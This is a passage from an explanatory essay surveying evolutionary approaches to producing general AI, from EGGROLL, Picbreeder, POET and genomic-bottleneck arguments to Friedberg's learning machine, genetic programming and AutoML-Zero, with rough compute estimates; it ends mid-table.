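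*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that makes much larger populations practical. Ordinary evolution strategies need a separate random number for every weight in every copy of the network. EGGROLL instead multiplies two short lists of random numbers to produce the changes for a grid of weights. For a 256 by 256 grid, it draws 512 numbers instead of 65,536. Copies can then share most of the calculation, which made training about a hundred times faster for networks with a billion weights. Each copy's changes are very restricted, but the average over many copies can change the weights in any direction.

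Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from random weights, without gradients. The model predicted text one character at a time and used only whole-number arithmetic. With a population of 1,048,576, it reached a test error of 3.40 bits per byte. A Transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58. (Lower is better, and a model that guessed every byte value equally often would score 8.)

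The result shows that selection on scores alone can train a language model from random weights. But the evolved model needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer, and neither predicted well. An error of 3.40 bits means the evolved model typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 9 percent, compared with 8 percent for the Transformer. The two networks also differed in design and arithmetic, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. A population of two did much worse on the same data. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that large populations are necessary for training from scratch.

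They also proved that mutations must become smaller as networks grow. If the mutation size σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of weights, the update approaches the ordinary gradient. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit on some fitness functions. A network with 100 times as many weights therefore needs mutations about a tenth as large, or smaller. With mutations this small, evolution strategies explore much less and mostly give a noisy estimate of the gradient that backpropagation calculates exactly. They remain useful where backpropagation can't be applied directly, as in networks with whole-number weights.

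Later work has improved the method without removing its main drawback. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that EGGROLL's restricted changes add little sampling noise in wide networks, about 0.1 percent at a width of 4,096. They also found a way to use one test for each random direction instead of two. In the same running time, their version did significantly better in eleven of fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights. But all fourteen settings began with trained models, so the results do not show that a search could train a model of that size from random weights.

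Even the from-scratch experiment had a substantial starting structure. Engineers chose the layout of the language model, and human writing determined its fitness. A population of a million is tiny compared with populations in nature, but each copy contributes more information than under simple selection, because the program uses all million scores to set the direction of the search instead of keeping only the best candidate.

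### Images that people bred

Two networks with identical behaviour can respond very differently to mutation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, each drawn by a CPPN, and picked one or more as parents. NEAT then mutated and mated the parents' networks to produce the next set. Visitors had no set target and chose whatever looked interesting, and over time they found thousands of recognisable images.

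One of these images was a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network that generated it into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layout and random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. Its image looked identical to the original.

Each hidden unit in a CPPN produces an image, just as the whole network does, so a researcher can look at all of them. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later units add features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units produce irregular patches, which become symmetrical only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's organisation "unified and factored", because one part handles each regularity, and the trained network's "fractured and entangled".

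In the bred network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make one eye wink while the rest of the image still looked like a skull. In the trained network, single-weight changes distorted the image and broke its symmetry. The same contrast appeared in two more Picbreeder images. The bred and trained networks had the same layout and kinds of units, so the difference lay in the weights. Representational bias therefore depends on a lineage's history as well as its encoding.

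The skull's ancestry suggests how this happened. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before any image resembled a skull. A face with eyes and a mouth came next, and the skull inherited both. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished image, and it could lower the error on the left and right halves separately.

However, this is weak evidence for unguided evolution because humans did the selecting. Visitors could recognise a face in a rough pattern and sense which images had potential, so the fitness function already included human vision and taste, including a tendency to like symmetry. A search for human-level cognition that relied on human judges would already be using the cognition it is meant to produce, and human attention would limit it to far fewer evaluations than a computer can run.

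Evolution probably wasn't the decisive difference either. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT evolved networks to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human selection. These networks had significantly more units and connections than the original networks. Kumar and colleagues infer that people's open-ended exploration may have mattered more than the choice between NEAT and gradient descent. This fits Kashtan and Alon's finding that a fixed goal tends to produce tangled circuits.

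The gradient-trained network may also have had an unusually poor chance to learn symmetry. It was trained on one image, so it had no need to represent symmetry as a rule. For a network trained on thousands of different skulls, it might be more efficient to learn symmetry once and reuse it. Kumar and colleagues accept that this could happen, and note that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right. But better answers do not prove that the internal organisation improved, since the gradient-trained network also produced a perfect skull without learning its symmetry.

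Kumar and colleagues also changed many weights together in random directions, to test whether the trained network is well organised in a way that single units do not reveal. The bred skull still varied more sensibly than the trained network's. It is harder to rule out that the choice of examples influenced the findings. The skull is one of the most striking of thousands of images, and the published comparison covers only three in depth. Kumar and colleagues also chose which weight changes to print, although they published the full set and consider the printed ones representative. Orderly responses to small changes are also only indirect evidence that a network would learn something new more quickly.

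### How much a good start saves

The measured reductions in search effort are modest compared with what a search for human-level cognition would need. On pole balancing, starting without hidden units reduced the effort about ninefold compared with starting from random layouts, and full NEAT needed about 1/175 as much effort as its fixed-layout version. Cotra's estimate of the computation in ancestral brains is nearly 14 orders of magnitude larger than the computation used in the largest training runs. The reductions could be much larger on harder problems, as the experiments with changing goals suggest, but a trend across small circuits is a poor basis for extrapolating that far.

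A small starting structure and a strong built-in bias can work well together. HyperNEAT begins with a tiny genotype, but its coordinates and its sine and Gaussian functions bias the search towards regular networks from the first generation. The number of parts at the start is therefore a poor measure of how much the designer has supplied. If a minimal start must also exclude such biases, the search has to evolve its own encoding before it can benefit from one, and none of these experiments measured how long that would take.

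## Experiments that combine evolution with learning during a lifetime

When selection sets every weight in a network, each test of the network provides only one score. An animal gets much more information during its life, because it can adjust its behaviour whenever something goes well or badly. Natural evolution produced brains that adjust their own connections, so it did not have to set the strength of each connection in an adult human brain.

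A search that combines evolution with lifetime learning has two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution varies what candidates inherit, such as a network's layout, its starting weights or the rule by which its weights change. In the inner loop, each candidate learns during its lifetime. Selection compares candidates by how well they perform with the help of learning, but offspring usually don't inherit what their parents learned. Evolution then only has to find a good learner, which may be far simpler than what it eventually learns. However, each evaluation takes more computation because it includes a lifetime of learning.

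### Twenty connections

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 that learning could steer evolution even if parents don't pass on what they learn. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) tested this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each organism has a network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations is of any use, so selection alone can't reach it through gradual improvements. Each connection has its own gene, which can be 1 (present), 0 (absent) or ? (a switch that learning can set). During its life, the organism tries random settings of its switches. If it finds the good network, it keeps those settings.

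Without switches, this is again a needle-in-a-haystack search, since an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none. Switches let an organism benefit from having only some of the genes correct. The table shows an organism's chances if none of its fixed genes is wrong and it can make 1,000 trials, a number chosen for illustration.

| Correct fixed genes | Switches | Chance per trial | Chance within 1,000 trials |
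|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 15 | 5 | 1 in 32 | nearly 100% |

When organisms can learn, each additional correct gene improves their odds of finding the good network, so selection can favor partial solutions. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the population solved the problem after producing far fewer than 2^20 organisms, while the same search without learning never solved it. Even if a non-learning organism had found the good network, mating with almost any other organism would have broken up the combination of genes. With learning, offspring that inherit only part of the combination can learn the rest. The pressure to fix the last few genes was very weak, because an organism with three connections left to learn needs only about eight trials.

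However, learning reduces the number of organisms needed, not the number of networks tested. If the three forms of each gene are equally common at the start, about one random organism in 5,600 will find the good network within 1,000 trials. But 5,600 organisms try about 5.6 million networks in total, while random guessing needs about a million on average. This is expected, because no method can beat blind search on the needle problem. Learning helps if a trial takes far fewer resources than a new organism. That is true of animals, as Hinton and Nowlan point out, but a program may need as much computation for a trial as for a new organism.

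In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, robots that evolved and also learned reached in eight generations the speeds that took 21 generations without learning, but they needed many more evaluations. According to the paper, the extra evaluations are justified because building and testing a new robot takes far more effort than trying another controller on an existing one. Animals are similar, since producing a new animal takes far more effort than having an existing one try a new behaviour.

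Hinton and Nowlan also assumed that an organism can recognise the good network on finding it, an ability that would have to evolve first. Their learning rule was random guessing, and they expected a better rule to help more on problems where partial success gives some guidance. They thought learning would help evolution little on a fitness landscape that selection can already climb easily.

### The genomic bottleneck

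In Hinton and Nowlan's model, every connection has its own gene. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated why a human brain cannot work like that:

1. The human genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, or a little under a gigabyte.
2. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections, which makes 10^14 connections.
3. Naming the target of one connection among 10^11 neurons takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits.
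4. A full list of connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

The list of connections is about 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if the genome encoded nothing else. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly above what his figures give. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 7,000 connections, which would fit in roughly 60,000 bits, and its wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next. Animals with large brains have to inherit compact wiring rules instead. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

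Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, rather than learned from experience by a general algorithm that the genome supplies. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. Other things being equal, a species that is 98 percent competent at birth will outcompete one that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. Learning is worth the delay if it leads to greater ability in the end, or if conditions change too fast for genetic change to keep up. For example, a fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

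The bottleneck has some advantages for an artificial search. The outer loop has to find at most 6 billion bits, and possibly far fewer, rather than 3.7 × 10^15. A small genome may also favour better designs. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes experiments in which an outer loop evolves a small genome and an inner loop trains the network it encodes. Limiting the genome's size guided the search towards simple circuit patterns that a network can reuse and adapt when its environment changes.

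But if Zador is right, the outer loop has to find a learning rule, the innate structure that lets an animal learn the right things quickly, and a developmental process that can turn compact rules into a working brain.

### Bodies that evolve while they learn

Part of that innate structure is the body. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, evolved simulated creatures with a round head and up to ten limbs, a design space of about 10^18 bodies. Every creature had to learn to control its body from scratch:

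1. The program creates 576 random bodies and gives each a neural network with random weights.
2. Each network learns by reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the actions that led to them, for 5 million interactions with the environment. The creature's fitness is its average reward near the end of this training.
3. The program picks four creatures at random and makes a mutated copy of the fittest one's body, for example with an extra limb or a different joint.
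4. The new creature learns from random weights, joins the population and displaces the oldest member. The program then returns to step 3.

A run trained about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations, with 20 billion interactions in total. It took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

Within those ten generations, the time creatures needed to reach a set level of performance fell by half. In one lineage on flat ground, the eighth-generation body matched the founder's final score in a fifth of the time, then doubled it. Gupta and colleagues had rewarded only performance at the end of training, not fast learning. They found that the later bodies were more stable and used less energy, which probably made them easier to control. Some of the gain may come from how they measured it, because a body that ends up with a higher score will often pass a fixed mark sooner too.

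Gupta and colleagues' tests on new tasks are harder to explain that way. They took the best bodies from three environments and trained each one from random weights on eight tasks it had not evolved for. Bodies from the hardest environment, where creatures had to push a box across rough ground, did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. The gap widened when they cut the training to a fifth.

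An outer loop of evolution can therefore make learning noticeably easier after only a few thousand evaluations. But engineers supplied the learning algorithm and evolution never changed it, so these runs did not test how long evolution would take to find one.

### AI-generating algorithms

The computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed in *AI-GAs* (2019) that the outer loop do nearly all of this work. An AI-generating algorithm would start from something simple and produce general AI without anyone designing the parts. He thought it would need to search for network architectures, search for learning algorithms, and automatically generate environments to learn in.

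Architecture search was the most advanced of the three when Clune wrote. It had already produced some of the best published results on standard image-recognition tests, where many researchers had spent years trying to improve results by hand.

Researchers had taken two main approaches to the search for learning algorithms. One keeps an ordinary learning rule, such as gradient descent, and looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task quickly. The other trains a recurrent network, which carries activity over from one moment to the next, to learn through changes in that activity while its weights stay fixed. Networks often overwrite what they learned before when they learn a new task. Clune and his collaborators also searched for networks that avoid this, and reached a series of 600 tasks. The outer loop, which searches for the learning algorithm, often uses gradients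 rather than selection, so an AI-generating algorithm might succeed without being an evolutionary search.

Clune considers supplying the environments the hardest part. He argues that rewarding intelligence directly fails because the score stays flat until a candidate is roughly as intelligent as a child. In an example he borrows from Stanley and Lehman, someone who gave IQ tests to bacteria and bred from the best would learn nothing from the scores. Agents that compete against copies of themselves face opponents that keep improving, but the game stays the same, so an agent playing Go against itself won't learn to write poetry however long it plays.

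Natural evolution kept creating new problems. Gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs created one for the microbes inside them. Clune therefore wants an algorithm that keeps inventing tasks along with agents that can solve them, and he expects general intelligence to eventually be the solution to some of those tasks.

### Evolving the tasks as well

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a small version of such an algorithm, with Clune as one of the senior authors. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and its tasks are obstacle courses. A few numbers describe each course: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one walker, whose network has random weights, on flat ground. It then does three things over and over:

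- It mutates courses on which the walker already scores at least 200. It keeps a new course only if the score there is between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and it prefers unusual courses. Once there are too many, the oldest ones go.
- It improves each walker on its own course with evolution strategies, testing 512 mutated copies of the network per step.
- It tries walkers on one another's courses from time to time. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

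Unlike organisms under Darwinian inheritance, walkers in POET pass on what they have learned, in the form of trained weights, so skills accumulate from course to course. POET's outer loop evolves the tasks rather than searching for a better learning algorithm.

Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved if a walker reached the end with a score of at least 230. To test whether the changing tasks mattered, they trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved, using the same evolution strategies for up to 16,000 steps. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on a course with high stumps. Walkers lose 100 points for falling, so these had learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle.

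Walkers did better when Wang and colleagues started them on flat ground and raised the difficulty step by step towards the target course. They allowed as many training steps as POET had used along the line of ancestors leading to its solution. These walkers often solved the easiest of three classes of course but fell well short on the harder two.

When Wang and colleagues stopped POET from copying walkers between courses, it solved none of the courses in the hardest class. One walker's history shows how copying helped. On flat ground it had learned to shuffle along in a crouch, and more training there brought no real improvement. Its descendant on a course with small stumps kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied that descendant back to the flat course, where it developed a faster upright walk and scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after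 the same amount of training. In each of three full runs, POET made about 19,000 attempts to find a better walker from another course, and about half succeeded.

The comparison favours POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues tested the other methods on courses that POET had already solved. They also gave the curriculum no computation to match what POET had used on its side branches, although those branches produced solutions to other courses. Users can't choose which course POET solves, so it would be awkward to use for a particular task. Still, direct training failed so completely that moderately more computation would probably not have made it succeed.

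Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Longer runs would not have led far beyond walking, because the courses vary only in a few numerical settings, each with a maximum. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, reports that the original POET still had trouble balancing the invention of new challenges with solving them.

Clune suggests widening the narrow range of courses by having a neural network generate the environments, which could in principle produce any task. In an early test, a generating network learned to make artificial training images for a second network. The images were unrecognisable, yet the second network learned to read handwritten digits four times faster from them than from real ones. Clune concedes that if a generator can produce every possible world, there may be too many to search. He suggests restricting it to worlds with realistic physics, which would mean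 building in more starting structure.

### Will people write the learner themselves?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in 2021 that people will write the learning algorithm themselves, so the computer will only have to run that algorithm, not an evolutionary search for it. If he is right, the time evolution took to produce the human brain is weak evidence of how long engineers will need.

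Clune expected hand-designed systems to stay ahead in the near to middle term, and the record since then mostly supports him. The language models that can now complete long software tasks learn by gradient descent, in architectures that people designed. Clune argues for automation because he thinks learned solutions win in the end. Engineers spent years designing the features that computer vision programs looked for, such as edges and textures, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook those programs. He expects the same to happen to architectures and learning rules as computing gets cheaper.

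Clune also doubts that people could build general AI by hand. He lists dozens of possible building blocks, from memory systems to methods of exploration, and notes that a version of one block may work with some of the others but not all. Combining them might take an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. This argument looks weaker than it did in 2019, because language models have gained a wide range of abilities from more data and computation without anyone assembling most of the blocks on his list. Clune thought the automated path was somewhat more likely to reach general AI first, but he was very unsure.

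Hannun's trade-off is another reason to automate the design of learning algorithms. A hand-written algorithm might exclude something that human-level cognition requires, and more training would not add it.

Zador's account suggests that Byrnes and Clune may both be overlooking what training data can provide. He describes the training of artificial networks as taking the place of both evolution and learning, since a network has to extract from its data what an animal partly inherits, and he suggests it might as well be called "supervised evolution". On this view, engineers with enough data, such as the human writing that language models learn from, can do without the outer loop even if they never work out what the genome contains.

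Byrnes is predicting what engineers will choose to do. His objection is a good reason for them not to run an evolutionary search, but it doesn't show that such a search would fail.

### What an outer loop costs

A calculation with round numbers illustrates how much the outer loop adds, though nobody knows how many generations or candidates would be necessary.

Suppose a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and learns for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. One lifetime then takes 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the estimate for training GPT-4. An outer loop with 250,000 generations of 10,000 candidates runs 2.5 × 10^9 such lifetimes, for a total of 2.5 × 10^33 FLOP. That is 40 million times less than Cotra's estimate of 10^41 for natural evolution. The table shows the effect of changing one or two of these numbers. The times assume a million chips that together sustain 10^21 FLOP/s.

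| Change | Total FLOP | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 × 10^33 | 79,000 years |
| Lifetimes of one year | 8 × 10^31 | 2,500 years |
| 100 candidates per generation | 2.5 × 10^31 | 790 years |
| 1,000 generations | 10^31 | 320 years |
| Lifetimes of 10^5 seconds (about a day) | 2.5 × 10^29 | 8 years |
| One-day lifetimes and 100 candidates | 2.5 × 10^27 | 29 days |

The last total is about the size of the largest training runs of 2026. But a colt would outperform a human baby in a one-day test. Humans may spend longer learning than any other animal, so short tests would tend to eliminate the learners that the search is meant to find.

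A compromise would be to test each generation in stages, giving all 10,000 candidates one day, the best 100 a year and the best three a full lifetime. This takes about 1,400 times less computation than giving every candidate a full lifetime, and would shorten the whole search from 79,000 years to 57. It would still eliminate any candidate that learns slowly at first but would later overtake the others.

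The calculation also starts from something like an ape, since 250,000 generations of 24 years each come to six million years, roughly the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. Without recombination, choosing the best of 10,000 candidates adds at most 13 bits per generation, or 3.3 million bits over the whole search. That is about 4 percent of the 80 million bits that Baum estimated for the program in human DNA, so most of the design would have to be present at the start. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world in which to learn.

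Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, estimated the cost of a search that starts with no information about its environment. Suppose that a learner with human abilities needs C bits of inherited design, and that the search can always find an improvement by changing R bits. In each generation it tries all 2^R possible changes and keeps the best, so it finishes after C/R generations. The time needed to test an agent grows in proportion to the bits it has accumulated, at κ years per bit. Adding up the tests gives

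cost = 1/2 × 2^R × κ × C^2/R

Raj took C to be 400 million bits and R to be 30. He assumed that a complete learner needs 25 years to show what it can learn, which makes κ about 6 × 10^-8 years per bit. The search would then require 1.7 × 10^17 years of agents' lives, which would take 170 million years with a billion agents living at once. At 10^15 FLOP/s per agent, it would need about 5 × 10^39 FLOP, a twentieth of Cotra's total.

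This result depends mostly on R, which measures how much has to change at once before selection can act on any benefit. Raj set R to 30 because 2^30 is about a billion, his population size, not because of evidence about brains. If R were 10, the computation would fall by a factor of 350,000, to about 1.5 × 10^34 FLOP. The search would take 40 million smaller steps instead of 13 million, so it would last about 500 million years with agents that learn in real time.

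## Programs evolved from basic operations

Raj assumed that a small change could always improve the design. Such changes are hard to find in computer programs, because altering a single instruction often breaks the program or doesn't change what it does. Researchers have nevertheless tried to evolve programs from basic operations since the 1950s.

### Friedberg's learning machine

In the summer of 1957, a Harvard medical student named Richard Friedberg tested whether a computer could learn to program itself. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he worked at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie and used an IBM 704 to simulate a much simpler machine, which he called Herman. One of its tasks was to compute the AND of two stored bits and put the answer in a given place. The method worked as follows:

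1. The computer generates a random program of 64 instructions.
2. It runs the program and checks whether the answer is right.
3. If the answer is right, each instruction becomes more likely to appear at the same position in later programs.

This forerunner of evolutionary search combined random variation with selection by results, but it scored individual instructions instead of copying whole programs.

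Herman learned some very simple tasks, but more slowly than blind guessing would have. Minsky (1961) wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports several hundred thousand errors before the first success. If both figures describe the same task, picking a new program at random for each attempt would have succeeded after a few hundred attempts. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he was not satisfied with how the machine had succeeded.

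Minsky gave two reasons for the failure. The first was the "mesa phenomenon", his term for a fitness landscape that is flat except for a few steep-sided peaks. A search that changes one instruction at a time mostly wanders on the flat part, while a search that draws whole programs at random at least tries a wider range of them. The second was credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a program made it succeed. An instruction that stores an answer is useful only if earlier instructions have computed it, so Minsky thought credit should go to groups of instructions that work together, such as subroutines.

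In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North improved the method and compared it with versions that did not score instructions. They concluded that scoring could help. Minsky disagreed because even the improved machines did slightly worse than chance. He thought the changes had helped only by making the search take larger steps, which brought it closer to random guessing.

Friedberg and colleagues did succeed when they split problems into parts and had the machine solve them in order of difficulty. Minsky noted that this success used no scoring of instructions. Splitting helped so much because the machine got credit for each part separately. If each of two tasks takes 300,000 attempts, a machine that gets separate credit needs about 600,000 attempts in total, while one that gets credit only when both are right needs 300,000 × 300,000, or 90 billion. *Some experiments in machine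 learning* estimated that such a combined task might take a million computer hours.

Minsky concluded that a learning system needs a graded series of easier problems before it can solve very hard ones, with each problem solvable by simple combinations of earlier solutions. Otherwise, he thought, its designers would have to supply advanced abilities at the start or rely on "fantastic exploratory processes found perhaps only in the history of organic evolution".

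### Koza's program trees

Genetic programming uses evolutionary search to write computer programs. John Koza established it as a field in the early 1990s. He represented each program as a tree, which avoids some of Herman's problems. The tree's leaves are inputs and constants, and each branching point is a function that combines the results from the branches below it. In crossover, two parent programs exchange randomly chosen branches, so a group of instructions that works together can move as a unit.

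Suppose the search has to find a formula for x² + x + 1 and scores each program by its total error at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2. Crossover might swap the constant 1 in one parent for the branch (x + 1) in the other:

| Program | Errors at the four points | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| First parent: (x × x) + 1 | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 4 |
| Second parent: (x + 1) × 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| First child: (x × x) + (x + 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
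| Second child: 1 × 2 | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 8 |

Both children are valid programs, because any branch that produces a number can replace any other. Swapping random lines between two ordinary programs would usually break both.

The user chooses the functions, the inputs and the score, and these choices strongly affect whether the search succeeds. The formula above needs only three operations if the search can use addition and multiplication, but the search could never find it with addition alone, because sums of x and constants always give a straight line.

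Koza tracked "human-competitive" results, which match or improve on something people had achieved, such as a patented invention. His 2010 survey listed 76 from across the field, including electrical circuits, antennas, controllers and game-playing programs. For the circuits, each evolved tree was a set of instructions for building one, and an existing simulator measured how well the resulting circuit worked.

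According to passages quoted in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Koza found that these results had become more numerous and complex roughly as computing power grew. His group's runs lasted 3.4 days on average. The longest took 28.8 days on a machine with 1,000 processors, or about 79 processor-years, and produced two patentable inventions. Koza expected faster computers to extend this progress, because an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes a decade later if computing power kept doubling every 18 months.

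The correlation shows that more computing helped, but not how much computing each further increase in difficulty would need. The inventions also came from fields where a simulator can score a partly working design, which is harder to do for most software.

### Why very deep programs stop improving

Koza's runs lasted few generations compared with natural evolution. In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (2022), William Langdon and Wolfgang Banzhaf evolved formulas for up to a million generations. Crossover produced trees with more than two billion instructions, some nested 20,000 levels deep. The populations kept improving, but the depth of the trees limited their progress.

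Their explanation is that deeply nested functions lose information. An AND function, for example, passes on a change in one input only if the other input is 1. If that happens half the time at each level, a change 20 levels down reaches the output about once in a million cases. Arithmetic also loses information when a program rounds a result or multiplies a changed value by zero. A mutation deep in the tree therefore usually changes neither the output nor the fitness, so selection can't act on it.

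Herman faced a different obstacle. Most of its mutations failed to help because the program did not work yet, whereas mutations in a very deep tree almost never change the output, even when the tree works well. More computing time mainly adds more inert code. Langdon and Banzhaf suggest evolving many shallower parts instead of one deeply nested expression, so that a change in any part has a short route to the output.

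### Yampolskiy's challenge

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy searched the literature for non-trivial software that evolution had produced from scratch and without human help, and found no examples. He counted a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. The evolved code could call existing libraries but could not start from an existing version of the program.

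The programs evolved from basic operations were modest. One review of the field found at most two nested loops in any of them, and most papers evolved formulas with neither loops nor memory. In a survey, researchers in genetic programming complained about their colleagues' reliance on toy problems. A 2017 system called AI Programmer took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and about 6 million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans".

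Yampolskiy thought that "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a better title for the paper on AI Programmer. That description is unfair, because there are about 10^24 possible strings of 17 letters and spaces, and a search without credit for partly correct output would have needed far more than 6 million generations. But a score based on a known target text is very easy to improve step by step, so the result is little evidence about whether such a search could find programs whose correct form nobody knows.

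He considered six explanations for the lack of evolved software:

- **Programming mistakes.** He thought it very unlikely that thousands of researchers had all implemented evolution incorrectly.
- **Algorithms that leave out something important about evolution.** He replied that critics should specify what is missing and simulate it.
- **Environments that are too simple.** He doubted this because the internet and virtual worlds such as Second Life are already complex.
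- **Too little computing power.** He considered this very likely, and compared it with neural networks, whose core ideas existed for decades before data and hardware made them successful.
- **Software that evolution cannot reach.** Working programs might be isolated from one another, with no path of small improvements between them.
- **A flaw in Darwin's theory.** He would accept this only after ruling out everything else.

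The review favours different explanations in different places. The abstract cites computational complexity, and the section on resources compares natural evolution with available computers, but the conclusion says that hill climbing fails because the space of working programs is large and broken up. Faster machines would eventually solve a shortage of computing, but they would help very little if no path of improvements existed.

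His reply about environments is also weak. A complex world helps only if programs leave more copies by solving its problems, and Second Life does not reward programs that way. Avida's populations evolved the hardest function only when simpler functions were also rewarded.

A contributor to the Peaceful Science forum's discussion of *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* objected that the real difficulty is the fitness function, which may be as complex as the software itself. Yampolskiy acknowledges this problem and asks how anyone could score an operating system without human users, whose testing would make each generation very slow. He answers that human programmers manage with the same requirements. But programmers can read a specification and reason about why code fails, while selection depends only on the score.

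He also quotes a theorem that if a genetic programming system takes its random numbers from a fixed formula, none of its output can contain more information than the system itself, plus a constant. This would seriously limit a search that started from minimal structure and received nothing from outside. The limit is easy to avoid in practice, because hardware can supply truly random numbers, and test data and simulated worlds also add information.

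Even if Yampolskiy is right about software, the consequences for cognition are less clear. Most software has to follow exact rules, and a single wrong instruction can stop it from running. Brains and neural networks usually keep working after a small change, so the fitness landscape may be smoother for a learner than for an operating system. Evolving a program that learns is therefore a better test for this question than evolving conventional software.

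### Evolving a learning algorithm

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) at Google started with empty programs and evolved complete machine learning algorithms, including the model, its starting values and the rule for adjusting them.

A program in AutoML-Zero has three parts. *Setup* prepares the memory, *Predict* calculates an answer from an example, and *Learn* uses the correct answer to change the memory. In the main experiments, the memory had room for 8 single numbers, 14 lists of numbers (vectors) and 3 grids of numbers (matrices). All of them start at zero.

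Each instruction applies one of 65 operations to the memory. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition, sines, averages, matrix multiplication and random sampling. They left out derivatives and everything specific to machine learning, so a program could compute gradients only by combining simpler operations.

To test a program, the computer runs *Setup* once and then alternates *Predict* and *Learn* over the training examples. It then runs only *Predict* on new examples and measures the error. The search repeats this cycle:

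1. Remove the oldest program from the population.
2. Pick ten programs at random and copy the best.
3. Usually mutate the copy by adding or removing an instruction, randomising all the instructions in one of its parts, or changing one instruction's inputs, output or constant.
4. Test the new program and add it to the population.

### How rare the working programs were

Real and colleagues first measured how often random programs work. To make success as easy as possible, they allowed only the operations that a known solution needed and fixed the programs' length. Even so, only one random program in 10^7 fitted straight-line relationships better than a standard method. On the hardest tasks that random search could solve, about one program in 10^12 succeeded. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

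The next experiment used data from small two-layer neural networks with random weights. Random search no longer found any solution, but evolution found a two-layer network and the backpropagation code to train it, in a program with 14 useful instructions.

Under the rules of the search, a random program has about a one in 10^32 chance of containing exactly the 11 instructions in that program's *Predict* and *Learn*. Many rearrangements would work equally well, but even if there were a billion of them, only about one random program in 10^23 would succeed. The need for a suitable *Setup* lowers the odds further. At the highest reported speed of 10,000 programs per second per process, the search's 1,000 processes would test about 4 × 10^12 programs in five days, at least ten orders of magnitude too few to expect random guessing to succeed.

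The search must therefore have found useful intermediate programs. A program that predicts with fixed weights can beat one that always answers zero, and adjusting one layer of weights helps even before the program adjusts the other. Friedberg's task had no such intermediate improvements because a program got the AND of two bits either right or wrong.

### The search with few restrictions

In the main experiments, the programs could use nearly all the operations and vary in length. They had to tell apart two kinds of object in tiny photographs, such as two classes from the standard CIFAR-10 collection, with each image compressed to between 8 and 256 numbers. In 13 of 20 experiments, the best evolved algorithm outperformed a two-layer network trained by gradient descent when both were tested on pairs of classes that the search had not used.

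Real and colleagues took the best algorithm, tuned its constants and tested it on full-sized images. It classified 84.1 percent of them correctly, compared with 82.2 percent for the two-layer network and 77.7 percent for a linear method that was tuned with the same amount of computing. It also did slightly better than the network on three other image collections.

After removing redundant code, they found four techniques in it that researchers already knew. They measured the importance of each by deleting it and tuning the rest again:

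| Technique in the evolved algorithm | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|
| Using the sum of all earlier weights to make predictions | 4.11 points |
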